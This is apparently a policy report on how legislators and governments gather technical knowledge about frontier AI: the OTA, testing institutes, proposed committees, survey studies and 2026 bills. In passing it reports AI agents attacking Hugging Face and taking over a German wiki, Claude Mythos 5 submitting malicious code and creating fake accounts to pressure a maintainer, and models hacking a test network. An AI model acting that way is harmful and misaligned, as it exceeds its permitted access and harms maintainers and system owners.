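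The best-known US briefing by people outside the AI companies took place on September 16, 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders invited all his colleagues to a private, bipartisan session on the "extraordinary dangers" of AI, scheduled to last an hour with three speakers (Curi, 2026, *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*).

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped create modern AI, left Google to speak freely about AI's risks. Tegmark's institute had paid for the IST survey of security officials. Ajeya Cotra of METR had helped investigate the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face. Stan (2026) pointed out in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* that nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was on the programme.

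Cotra was well qualified to explain the pace of AI because she could have shown senators METR's measurements next to her own mistaken forecast from January, though it is unknown whether she did. No attendance list seems to have been published, and no senator who attended appears to have described the session publicly.

Tegmark said afterwards that concern about AI was finally breaking through in Washington, and he called for an "FDA for AI", a regulator modelled on the US agency that approves medicines (Cirrone, 2026, *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*). He has spent years trying to raise such concern, so his optimism isn't much evidence that any senator changed their mind.

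There was little sign of agreement in the following fortnight. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) found Republicans on Capitol Hill dismissing apocalyptic warnings as a money grab by AI companies. That suspicion is reasonable when a chief executive gives the warning, but it is a poor answer to Hinton, Tegmark and Cotra, who were not there to sell a model. These Republicans may not have heard the three speak. Sanders unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence the same day, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). By the end of the month, the Senate's bipartisan talks on AI safety had stalled, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

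Two weeks is a short time to look for an effect, and any later change in views would be hard to trace to this one-hour briefing because Congress was already alarmed. Five days before the briefing, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) described the reaction to warnings from Anthropic insiders that AI could end humanity. One Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had just resigned over safety, and Sanders cited his resignation post in the invitation.

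Two weeks after the private briefing, Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, told a Senate subcommittee that AI companies were trying to automate the whole process of AI research. He put the chance of their succeeding by the end of 2028 at about 50% (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). His forecast may be too early, given how AI agents had performed at open-ended research in July. But he gave a date, a probability and a fairly clear description of the event in a recorded session, so senators can check his forecast against what happens. They can't do that with anything Cotra may have told them in private.

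### What each side leaves out

Companies mostly leave out their failures, as OpenAI did with the wiki incident.

ControlAI is more open about its own difficulties, and García Martínez advises other advocates to be honest about how certain they are. But she also states as fact that superintelligence "cannot be developed safely or controllably", and says the leading AI experts see the danger as extinction, which is true of only some of them. A politician who heard only this wouldn't learn about Yann LeCun's doubts, or the late dates many experts give for AGI.

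Scientists without a product to sell are better placed to explain these disagreements, but only if the organiser invites both sides. Sanders already supported a bill to pause AI development, and in August he had written to three company heads that they were "losing control" of their technology (Sanders (2026)). At an earlier public panel he held, all four scientists agreed that warnings such as Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity were not overstated, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists*. The British parliamentary group that heard LeCun had the opposite imbalance. The House roundtable in April was more balanced. According to Rep. Min's office, it included AI executives, academics and companies that use the technology.

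ControlAI's briefings went mainly to backbenchers and peers, while the ministers who write AI policy heard about the technology mostly from the industry and its allies. lgonza and the co-author counted at least 530 meetings about AI between British ministers and the industry or its allies in the five quarters to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. At the technology department, industry representatives outnumbered all others by almost nine to one. These figures don't show what anyone discussed, and meeting companies is part of a minister's job.

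## Staff, advisory offices and government testing institutes

In 1963 Edward Bartlett, a senator from Alaska, complained that Congress took its scientific advice from "the very scientists who will spend the money" it was voting on. He said the president could consult the whole scientific community, while Congress had no independent source. Members of Congress are in much the same position today when they hear about a new AI model from the company that sells it. In 1972 Congress voted to set up its own technology office.

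### The Office of Technology Assessment

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) ran from 1974 to 1995 to give Congress "early indications" of the good and bad effects of new technology. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, only a committee chair, the office's board or its director could initiate a study. The chair could act alone or on behalf of the senior minority member or a majority of the committee, while the director had to consult the board first.

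Twelve legislators sat on the board, six from each chamber and six from each party, and the chair alternated between the House and the Senate. The office was less balanced than its board, because committee chairs requested the studies and Democrats chaired every House committee until the office's final year.

About 200 people, including contractors, worked at the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). They held workshops with outside experts and sent drafts to other experts for review. According to Physics Today's *The dream of a more science savvy Congress refuses to die*, a finished assessment gave Congress several policy options but didn't recommend one. The OTA produced around 750 publications in 23 years, or about 33 a year. That total includes background papers, case studies and workshop proceedings, so there were fewer full assessments.

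Republicans won both chambers in 1994 and closed the office the next year as part of a wider effort to shrink government. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee that funded it, said that other agencies did "very much the same thing", though he admitted that the OTA had "done a good job". In *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, Moran (2026) blames a conservative movement infuriated by the office's success. Ideology did play a part, since many conservatives resented a study that had cast doubt on Ronald Reagan's planned missile shield. But some of the complaints were older and came from both parties. In 1979 Jim Sasser, a Democratic senator, told the office that his colleagues thought its studies were mediocre and mostly went unused.

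Congress defunded the OTA but never repealed the law that created it, so it could reopen the office by funding it and appointing a new board. In May 2025, 34 House Democrats asked for $6 million to do that, according to Capitol Hill Citizen (2025). Mark Takano, a California Democrat, sponsored revival bills in five successive Congresses, but his support in the House has shrunk. His 2019–2020 bill had 51 co-sponsors, including the Republican Elise Stefanik, while his 2023–2024 bill had 11, all Democrats. Thom Tillis, a Republican, backed the later bill in the Senate. These details about the two bills come from CSRL's *Office of Technology Assessment (OTA)*, a fact sheet that favours revival.

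### Who advises Congress now

The Congressional Research Service (CRS) privately answers questions from members of Congress and writes short reports for them. It has had roughly 600 staff in recent years, who cover subjects from farm subsidies to treaties. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending, set up a science and technology team in 2019. The team has grown from 49 people to more than 100, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, but the GAO had planned for 140, and the team has to cover every technology.

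The GAO published 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, fewer than one a year. In February 2026, Republicans on the House Science Committee asked it to review federal and state AI rules, according to the American Institute of Physics bulletin *The Week of Feb 23 2026* (2026). That request is closer to the GAO's usual work, and auditors are well suited to it, but the committee won't learn from a review of the rules how fast the models are improving.

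Politicians leave much of the learning about AI to their aides, whose average age is 27. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre think tank, told Transformer that people come to him saying "my boss wants to do something on AI" but have no further instructions. The think tank runs a fellowship that trains conservative staff and co-sponsors a network that takes senior policymakers to San Francisco to hear from AI companies.

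Other fellowships bring in people who already have technical knowledge. TechCongress places technologists in members' offices, and the Horizon Fellowship places experts in Congress and federal agencies. Critics say such programmes too often have links to the technology industry. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute thinks they do some good but asks why Congress relies on outsiders to supply people it could hire itself.

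Permanent staff would help Congress preserve institutional knowledge and would have fewer conflicts of interest, but they would not necessarily know more about the latest models. Someone who left an AI company for a permanent government job in 2023 was an expert on GPT-4 and would have to work hard to stay current. New fellows arrive with recent experience, so an office tracking AI probably needs both fellows and permanent staff.

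At Congress's request, the National Academy of Public Administration looked for gaps in this advice in a 2019 study. It found a "modest gap" in Congress's contacts with leading scientists, and staff wanted a standing list of experts to call, according to AIP. The academy recommended strengthening CRS and GAO and creating an office for a congressional science adviser. It did not evaluate reopening the OTA, so the lack of a recommendation to do so shouldn't be taken as evidence against reopening it.

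Similar ideas returned in July 2026 in draft bills from the federal National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology. The *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* would make the GAO's technology team permanent by law, and the commission also wants funding for the team to look further ahead. The *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* would create the science adviser's office.

Britain's Parliament has had its equivalent, the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, since 1989. MPs, peers and outside experts sit on its board. Its main product is a peer-reviewed briefing of about four pages, which an MP with three to five staff can realistically read. The office published an explainer on AI in December 2023 and a briefing on AI policy in January 2024, before the release of any model that companies now sell as their best.

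### Reports on models that change within months

The most common complaint about the OTA was that it was slow. Several participants at a 2018 Georgetown University workshop recalled that its reports could take 18 months or more to publish. Robert Walker, a former Republican chairman of the House Science Committee, said in 2001 that the reports too often arrived after Congress had made its decision.

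At METR's latest doubling time, the tasks that AI models can handle become 32 times as long in 18 months. Writers can update the figures in an 18-month study just before publication, but reviewers then have little time to check the newest and most important ones.

Congress has had this problem without the OTA. A House task force on AI published a 253-page report with 89 recommendations on December 17, 2024 (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024, *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report*). Three days later OpenAI announced o3, which was much better at reasoning than the models then on sale.

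The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) is the main scientific summary of AI's abilities and risks that governments share. Thirty countries, the EU, the United Nations and the OECD nominated experts to advise on it, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, chaired the writing. The writers finished in early December 2024, before test results for the same model, o3, came out. Bengio had to add a note before publication, warning that the results could change the assessment of how fast AI was advancing.

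An annual report was too slow for the subject, so Bengio's team published shorter updates in October and November 2025. A second full report followed in February 2026. Like an OTA assessment, the report doesn't recommend policies, which makes it easier for governments that disagree about regulation to use the same facts. However, so many experts could agree only on a broad conclusion about the central question of pace. The first report concluded that AI might advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly in the coming months and years. That range accurately reflected their disagreement, but it was too wide for a finance minister to use in planning a budget.

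Defenders of a revived OTA reply that long assessments were only part of its work. The office also gave briefings, testified, held workshops and wrote short memos for committees that needed quick answers. In its early years, some critics accused it of producing too many short analyses. Defenders also point to Germany, which kept its parliamentary technology office and had a study of generative AI within six months of ChatGPT's launch. That was fast for a parliament, though OpenAI had already released GPT-4 by then.

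Rush Holt, a physicist and former Democratic representative, has argued that many OTA reports stayed useful for years. For AI, this is probably true of explanations but not of measurements. Some politicians told ControlAI's staff that a model must be conscious to scheme against its developers. They would have learned something from a good 2023 report on how companies train models, because that explanation has not changed much, but a 2023 report on what the models could do would mislead them. A congressional office could publish the two separately, as a long guide revised every year or two and a single page of test scores updated every month. The scores are mostly public, so updating the page would take very little staff time.

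A revived OTA could not easily produce its own scores, because the 1972 law, which is still in force, forbids it to run laboratories or test facilities. Congress would have to change the law or give the office access to another body's results.

There are also doubts about whether the OTA can regain political support. The R Street Institute's *Rebuilding a technology assessment office in Congress*, a 2018 paper that Kosar co-wrote, makes a right-of-centre case for revival but acknowledges that many conservatives distrust the old office. It quotes the Republican senator Ron Johnson on his colleagues' grasp of technology: "Most of us are Gilligan. There aren't a whole lot of professors." Gilligan was the hapless sailor in a 1960s television comedy whose castaways also included a professor.

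### Testing models before and after release

An AI testing institute can give leaders its own measurements of a new model, which neither an advisory office nor a summary of published research can provide. Before a release, the institute depends on the company for access to the model, usually under a voluntary agreement and for a limited time. Its staff check, among other things, whether the model can help someone break into computers or make biological weapons, and whether its safeguards work. They report their findings to the company so it can fix problems before the launch. After the release, the institute can spend more time on testing and try harder tests. In late 2024, the British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release, and published the results.

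The UK AI Security Institute's more recent work includes the comparison that the Mythos demonstration in Congress lacked. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) describes tests on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models broke into it unaided in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for the newer one. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. No model had beaten even the institute's smaller, weakly defended network until a preview of Anthropic's Mythos did so in April.

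A minister who read that page would learn that AI had gone from hacking an easy network to hacking a very hard one in about eight months. The result doesn't show that a criminal could do the same to a real bank for $168, because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. These conditions made GPT-6 Astra's result look better, but they don't explain why the institute's results kept improving so quickly.

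The institute has also published embarrassing findings about its own work. In a July test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute published an incident report on August 4 and a longer investigation in October. By contrast, OpenAI acknowledged its agents' takeover of the German wiki only after Reuters reported it.

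British ministers see more of the institute's work than MPs outside the government, who mostly depend on what it publishes. The institute is part of the technology department, so its staff can show ministers results that never become public, including details that would help an attacker and information that companies provide in confidence. The institute can also compete for technical staff more easily than a parliament can, because the government has exempted it from the usual limits on civil service pay.

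### The American centre goes quiet

The US counterpart is a small division of the Commerce Department. The administration renamed it from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.

In June 2026 Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations, according to The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026). The Standing, a small website that tracks government decisions, reports that the centre had already published more than 40. Companies would still submit their models, but the results would go into a classified process run by national security agencies.

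*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, confirmed in November that the centre had stopped publishing. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its own offices. The centre had no permanent leader. One director had lasted only days in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months.

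A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a similar account from The Information, in which three senior officials were to move to the White House and report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. The Information cited a White House official, so the evidence for the move does not come only from critics who have left the government.

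Some critics told the Associated Press they worried that the White House could soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others thought the centre might gain influence, and perhaps money, by working more closely with the president's staff. Nobody has published an example of an altered finding. The president's advisers may now hear more about frontier models than they did in the spring, but senators without access to the classified process hear less. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped.

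Testing institutes have good reason to keep some results secret, since a full account of how a model broke into a network could show others how to do it. But the British institute publishes which model succeeded, how often and at what cost, while withholding the method. The American centre could do the same, and the success rates would be enough to help legislators follow the pace of AI.

Money limits the centre too, as a comparison of annual sums shows.

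| What the money pays for | Amount |
|---|---|
| US testing centre | $10 million |
| UK AI Security Institute | About $80 million |
| OTA when it closed, in today's dollars | $45 million |
| Revived OTA, as House Democrats requested in 2025 | $6 million |
| Revived OTA, estimate by the policy analyst Zach Graves | Close to $100 million |
| Lobbying by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 | $48.5 million |

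The British figure is based on the Associated Press's estimate that the American centre has about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The lobbying totals and the cost of the OTA come from Transformer. Although much of the lobbying concerned subjects other than AI, the four companies spent more on it in a year than the OTA cost to run, and nearly five times what the government spends on its testing centre. The $6 million request would have covered only a fraction of the OTA's cost.

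### Claims taken on faith

In the IST survey, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found broad agreement among officials that the government lacks a dedicated, independent capacity to test AI systems and verify companies' claims about them. Respondents complained of years of underinvestment and of having no reliable way to measure frontier models. According to the survey report, as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, a government without its own tests must "take capability claims on faith rather than measurement".

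The complaint covers two tasks. A general needs to know whether a particular AI system will work in a particular aircraft, which requires test ranges and people who know the aircraft. A president or senator who wants to know how fast AI is improving needs much less, mainly early access to new models and a set of tests that stays the same for a few years. The American centre was already doing some of the second task when it stopped publishing, so "no capacity" would be too strong. But its budget was small, and it relied on models that companies chose to submit.

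Respondents also worried that the government relies so heavily on the industry's experts that companies could shape the rules that apply to them. Independent testing would reduce this danger but not remove it, because many of the best testers have worked for the companies or might want to later. The British institute's higher pay may help it keep its testers.

A good measurement is also of little use if nobody is responsible for acting on it. Respondents told IST that no institution has a way to respond if someone notices a warning sign that AI is escaping human control. A testing institute can tell a minister that a model has crossed a threshold, but someone has to decide in advance what the threshold is and what to do when a model crosses it.

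### A committee for AI

Several proposals from the autumn of 2026 would have members of Congress specialise in AI themselves. The most ambitious is *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026), by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. It calls for a committee drawn from both chambers. The center is most concerned about AI that automates AI research, which it considers urgent enough for Congress to act decisively.

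Two senators have suggested a smaller step, a select committee in the Senate alone. Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, called for a bipartisan committee to coordinate AI policy, according to *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026). In November John Hickenlooper made the same suggestion in a letter to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He wanted a committee with "the power and resources to help the Senate keep pace" with AI. He also wrote that it would help position Democrats as the party Americans trust on AI, an argument that won't help recruit Republicans. Senate Democrats were still debating how best to set limits on AI quickly, according to *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (Associated Press, 2026).

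A permanent group of members could follow AI from year to year. In June 2025, Jack Clark told a House committee whose main subject was China that powerful AI might be possible by late 2026. A committee on AI could invite him back every six months and ask how his forecast compared with actual progress. With its own staff, it could also keep a record of each company's predictions.

One precedent is the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress created in 1946 for another fast-moving and largely secret technology. The law required the government's atomic agency to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", so its members knew far more about nuclear weapons than their colleagues did. Critics came to see the committee as a promoter of the nuclear industry it was supposed to oversee, and Congress abolished it in 1977. An AI committee whose members spent years dealing with the same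 few companies could also start promoting the industry it oversees.

The duty to inform is the part most worth copying. The Senate's intelligence committee already sees secrets that other senators don't, and a committee on AI could have similar access to the American centre's unpublished results. Hickenlooper doesn't specify in his letter whether the "power" he has in mind would include such access.

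## Whether technical knowledge changes the policies leaders support

A committee on AI would let some members of Congress learn far more about the technology than their colleagues. They might ask better questions but still vote the same way. Nobody seems to have taught a group of politicians about AI and compared their votes with those of a similar group that wasn't taught. The strongest study so far, a 2021 field experiment, measured whether legislators' offices responded to an email.

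### Emails to 7,300 state legislators

Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, who run an AI governance research group at Purdue University, worked with a nonpartisan AI think tank to email about 7,300 US state legislators. They wanted to know whether stories about AI catch politicians' attention as well as expert information does (Schiff and Schiff, 2023, *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*).

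Schiff and Schiff wrote six versions of the email and assigned them to legislators at random. Two told a story, two offered neutral facts with a fact sheet, and two served as the control, only describing the think tank and linking to its website. Within each pair, one version was about economic and technological competition and the other was about ethics. In an article for a London School of Economics blog, they explain that one story was about the rivalry between the United States and China, and the other was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. The emails also invited legislators to a webinar in December 2021.

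An office counted as engaged if someone there clicked through to the material or registered for or attended the webinar. Expert information raised engagement by 28% compared with the control, and stories raised it by 34%. These are relative increases, so if 10 in every 100 control offices had engaged, about 13 in 100 would have engaged with either of the other kinds of email.

Because the emails were randomly assigned, their content caused the difference. But the stories and the expertise may not have been responsible, since the control email linked to an organisation's home page, which is less interesting than a fact sheet or an account of a wrongful arrest.

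The result surprised Schiff and Schiff, because governments put so much effort into acquiring AI expertise through task forces and fellowships. The ethical emails also did as well as the economic ones, regardless of the legislator's party. The experiment measured curiosity, so it doesn't show that advocates can leave out numbers. Someone who clicks on a story about Robert Williams may not learn how often facial recognition makes mistakes.

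Several things must also happen before a click changes a vote. If an aide opened the link, the aide would have to learn something from it and pass it on to the legislator, who would then have to change position because of it. Suppose a story gets three more offices in every hundred to click, and a third of those legislators change their minds, which is probably a generous estimate. That would change one vote in a hundred.

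Legislators can also engage with a message without agreeing with it. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021), in *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, showed state legislators messages in favour of public investment in childcare and found that stories could reduce their support for it. Nobody knows whether the AI stories had a similar effect.

Offices in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged more with the emails, as did offices in states that had not yet passed laws on AI. These are correlations, since the researchers couldn't assign these traits at random. They still suggest that the legislatures with the least information are also among the hardest to reach.

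There is experimental evidence that information can change a legislator's position, but only on subjects other than AI. *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer, 2018) describes an experiment that gave policy research on pending bills to randomly chosen members of a state legislature. In his dissertation, *Legislating while Learning* (2018), Zelizer concludes that staff briefings help legislators decide what position to take.

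Most state legislators have no settled opinion on most bills, so a briefing may supply nearly everything they know about a bill. The same was probably true of AI in 2021. By late 2026, members of Congress have heard about AI from party leaders, companies and campaigners, so another briefing is likely to matter less.

### Party and the choice of rules

In December 2021 the same researchers invited the legislators to take a survey and received answers from 129 offices in 44 states, a response rate of about 2%. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports the results alongside four studies of state AI laws.

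Nearly all respondents (96%) wanted careful management of AI, and 65% thought it better to start regulating immediately than to wait. The parties did not differ significantly on the urgency or the ethical risks, but they disagreed considerably about what the government should do.

| View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Would support a law on data privacy | 70% | 61% |
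| Governments need to regulate AI formally | 67% | 38% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in police use | 51% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in self-driving cars | 28% | 31% |

The sample included roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans. Even if they had been chosen at random, a gap between the parties of less than about 18 percentage points could easily be due to chance. The gaps on formal regulation, policing and weapons are well above that. Because so few people replied, those who did may also have cared more about AI than those who didn't.

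Republicans were also about 31 points less likely to want more AI expertise inside government. This makes a lack of knowledge harder to fix, because a legislator who distrusts government may not want to pay for experts to inform it.

Legislators in the survey reported how much they had heard about AI and whether they had worked on AI policy. Jacobson and colleagues compare the survey answers by party but not by how much legislators knew about AI, so their study can't show whether well-informed Republicans and Democrats had more similar views than less-informed ones. That comparison would be worth publishing, though with 129 respondents it could detect only a large difference.

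Hatz and colleagues found the same pattern among local officials, whose support for regulation rose after the release of ChatGPT. Democrats and Republicans expected similar effects from AI but wanted different policies. If people already agree about what AI will do but disagree about policy, more information about AI probably won't resolve that disagreement.

### Idaho, Illinois and Colorado

The four state laws show how such disagreements affect legislation. In 2019 Idaho took up a bill on software that estimates whether a defendant can safely go free before trial. The first version required proof that the software was free of bias. Some legislators denied that racial bias was a concern, and others doubted that anyone could check for it. The sponsor, Republican Greg Chaney, dropped the requirement but kept a rule that the public must be able to inspect how the software works. The bill then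 passed unanimously.

A computer science professor's testimony played a key part in the debate, as did the head of the American Bail Coalition, a trade group that helped draft the bill. The coalition's members insure bail payments and lose business when courts release people without bail, so they had a commercial reason to want limits on the software. They wanted much the same thing as the people who understood the technology, and legislators heard from both.

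In Illinois, a 2019 bill with support from both parties required employers to tell job applicants when AI would review their video interviews, and to get their consent. Two years later, a small group of Republicans voted against an amendment that required some employers to report the race of the people they interviewed and hired. Legislators had more time to learn about AI before the second vote, but the dispute was about how much paperwork the government should demand of small businesses.

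Colorado offers the best case that experts influence legislators. In 2021 the state passed a law governing AI in insurance pricing on a party-line vote, after hearings at which no academics testified. The following year, six academics supported a bill to restrict facial recognition in schools and policing, and some Republicans voted for it, including vocal opponents of the insurance bill.

Jacobson and colleagues think that academics can make agreement between the parties more likely. But the two Colorado bills differed in other ways. Ten insurance associations opposed or sought to weaken the first, while only two witnesses opposed the second, one of them from the facial recognition company Clearview AI. An association of police chiefs also favoured a pause in buying the technology. These differences make it impossible to say how much the professors contributed. The researchers also looked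 only at bills that became law, which leaves out any that failed despite expert support.

### Officials who already use AI

Using an October 2020 survey of 690 local officials, Horowitz and Kahn (2021) found in *What influences attitudes about artificial intelligence adoption* that officials who said they used AI more were more supportive of self-driving cars and autonomous surgery. This suggests the opposite of the common claim that those who know AI best fear it most, at least for the AI of that time.

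Officials received an experience score from 0 to 3, with one point each for using AI at work, using it at home, and using a service such as Netflix or Pandora that recommends films or music. Each additional point was associated with an increase of 0.235 in support for self-driving cars, on a five-point scale, and 0.165 for autonomous surgery. After controlling for age, education, party and several other factors, the most experienced officials were about 0.7 points more supportive of self-driving cars than the least experienced.

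Results for other uses of AI were mixed. Experience with AI was associated with greater support for five of the nine uses in the survey, including planning for natural disasters and answering emergency calls. There was no significant link for the other four: facial recognition, monitoring the public, prison sentences and military force. The paper's abstract lists facial recognition among the uses that officials familiar with AI favoured, but the regression results don't support that.

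None of this shows that using AI makes officials like it, because someone who enjoys new technology will probably both use more of it and favor self-driving cars. Watching Netflix is also a poor measure of technical knowledge, and nothing in the survey resembled a frontier model. An official could reasonably welcome AI that helps plan for floods but fear AI that does its own research.

Hatz and colleagues found that officials with more education were more optimistic about innovation, but also more worried about surveillance and more supportive of privacy rules. Neither they nor Horowitz and Kahn tested the effect of a computer science degree.

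### Four members of Congress with technical training

Too few legislators have technical training for a survey of them to be very informative, but their proposals can be compared. Bill Foster is a physicist, Ted Lieu has a degree in computer science, and Jay Obernolte has a master's degree in AI and ran a video game company. Don Beyer, a former car dealer, began studying machine learning while in Congress.

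| Member | Party and state | Measures in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bill Foster | Democrat, Illinois | A Congressional Office of Technology |
| Ted Lieu | Democrat, California | Power to shut down dangerous AI systems |
| Don Beyer | Democrat, Virginia | A caucus on AI safety; a Congressional Office of Technology |
| Jay Obernolte | Republican, California | Audits and incident reports under national rules; a Congressional Office of Technology |

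Lieu and Obernolte introduced competing proposals on the same day, July 23, 2026. Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies. By late November, Lieu had won a place in the House Democratic leadership and wanted Congress to approve the shutdown powers before the newly elected members took their seats, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

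Obernolte's FRONTIER Act would mainly require developers of frontier models to disclose information. They would have to publish descriptions of their models, plan for risks, report serious incidents and submit to independent audits, with requirements varying by company size. The bill would also set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

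Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, traces the House bill to a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte released in June with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. That 269-page draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*).

A member of Congress could support both July bills, since an audit might find a danger early and a shutdown order could deal with one the auditors missed. But the bills show different priorities. Lieu would give the government emergency power to act against a company, while Obernolte would make companies disclose more and keep them from having to follow fifty sets of rules.

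Lieu and Obernolte do not seem to disagree about the pace of AI. Lieu said that month that AI had accelerated much faster than he had thought possible. Obernolte said it was "advancing rapidly" when he announced his July bill, and had said the same in June, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). He took this as a reason for Congress to be thoughtful and to protect American innovation.

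Rapid progress could support either side of the argument about state laws. Three years is short for a federal law, but if METR's fastest doubling time of 3.6 months held throughout, the tasks that AI can complete would become about a thousand times as long. A legislator who expects progress anywhere near that fast might want to keep the states free to respond when Congress is slow. Another might prefer one set of rules that Congress can revise quickly, with an end date to make sure it does. Technical knowledge helps legislators forecast progress but doesn't settle how far to trust Congress or the states.

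Technical training may matter more than party in whether leaders support building technical expertise in government. In October 2026 Foster, Beyer and Obernolte joined two other members to lead a campaign for a new technology office in Congress (Rep. Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026)). Mark Takano's previous attempt to revive the old office had no Republican co-sponsor in the House, and Republican state legislators were much less supportive than Democrats of building expertise in government. Obernolte, a Republican, may have backed the new office because he knows how hard it is to follow AI without technical staff, but he is only one legislator and may have had other reasons.

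### Do those who know AI fear it?

The most drastic bills come mostly from members without technical training, which suggests that knowledge doesn't lead to fear. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, who have proposed a ban on superintelligence, are not technologists. Neither is Adam Schiff, a lawyer who wants monitors inside every AI company. All three have proposals that go further than Obernolte's.

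The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that members who have studied AI seem to take its dangers seriously. Even Obernolte's bill would require companies to assess the risk of catastrophe. In September, Beyer joined Trahan in pressing House leaders to act immediately (Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026)). Two months later he helped found a caucus on AI safety (Rep. George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026)), and by December he had a draft bill of his own.

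But many members without technical training also take the dangers seriously. Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who introduced the kill switch bill with Lieu and founded the caucus with Beyer, is a lawyer. He also asked one of the best questions at the June 2025 hearing, about AI that does its own research. Beyer's interest in AI presumably came before his studies, so his degree can't explain it. Four people are far too few to separate the effect of training from the effects of party, district or temperament.

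Researchers disagree about AI at least as much as politicians do. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun both know as much about neural networks as anyone alive, but Hinton warns that AI could wipe out humanity, while LeCun thinks it is still very far from matching human intelligence.

### Better questions and workable laws

Knowledge does seem to affect the reasons people give for their views. Horowitz and Kahn asked officials to explain their views on self-driving cars in their own words. Officials with no experience of AI made up 40% of the sample but 60% of those who mentioned human control. Those with the most experience were more likely to raise legal and regulatory questions. This is another correlation, though people who know a subject plausibly worry about more specific things.

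Specific technical questions matter most when someone has to write the law. A company can shut down a model that runs only on its own computers, but it can't recall one that the public has already downloaded. Anyone drafting a kill switch law needs to know this, whether or not they fear AI. A legislator who doesn't know it could vote for a law that can shut down Anthropic's or OpenAI's models but does nothing about a downloaded Chinese model.

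Most members will never learn such details, and may not have to. In the Niskanen Center's podcast episode *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, a political scientist says that when legislators move to a new committee in the middle of a term, colleagues who usually co-sponsor bills with them start voting with them more often on that committee's subjects. The colleagues have learned nothing new about the subject themselves, but they can now follow someone who is better informed.

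If that also happens with AI, a few well-trained members could influence many votes, though not all for the same policies. Democrats who copied Lieu would vote for emergency shutdown powers, while Republicans who copied Obernolte would vote for audits and a single set of national rules.

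## Why awareness has or has not led to law

A well-informed member of Congress can sway colleagues only when there is something to vote on. By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law on frontier models, although AI agents had broken into other companies' systems and the heads of the leading AI companies had called for a slowdown. One possible explanation is that some members had not been learning about AI, as Schiff suspected of some of his colleagues. Others may understand the problem but disagree about the remedy, or have reasons to wait, such as an election, pressure from lobbyists or the rivalry with China. Or leaders may want to act but work in institutions that can't move quickly.

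| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
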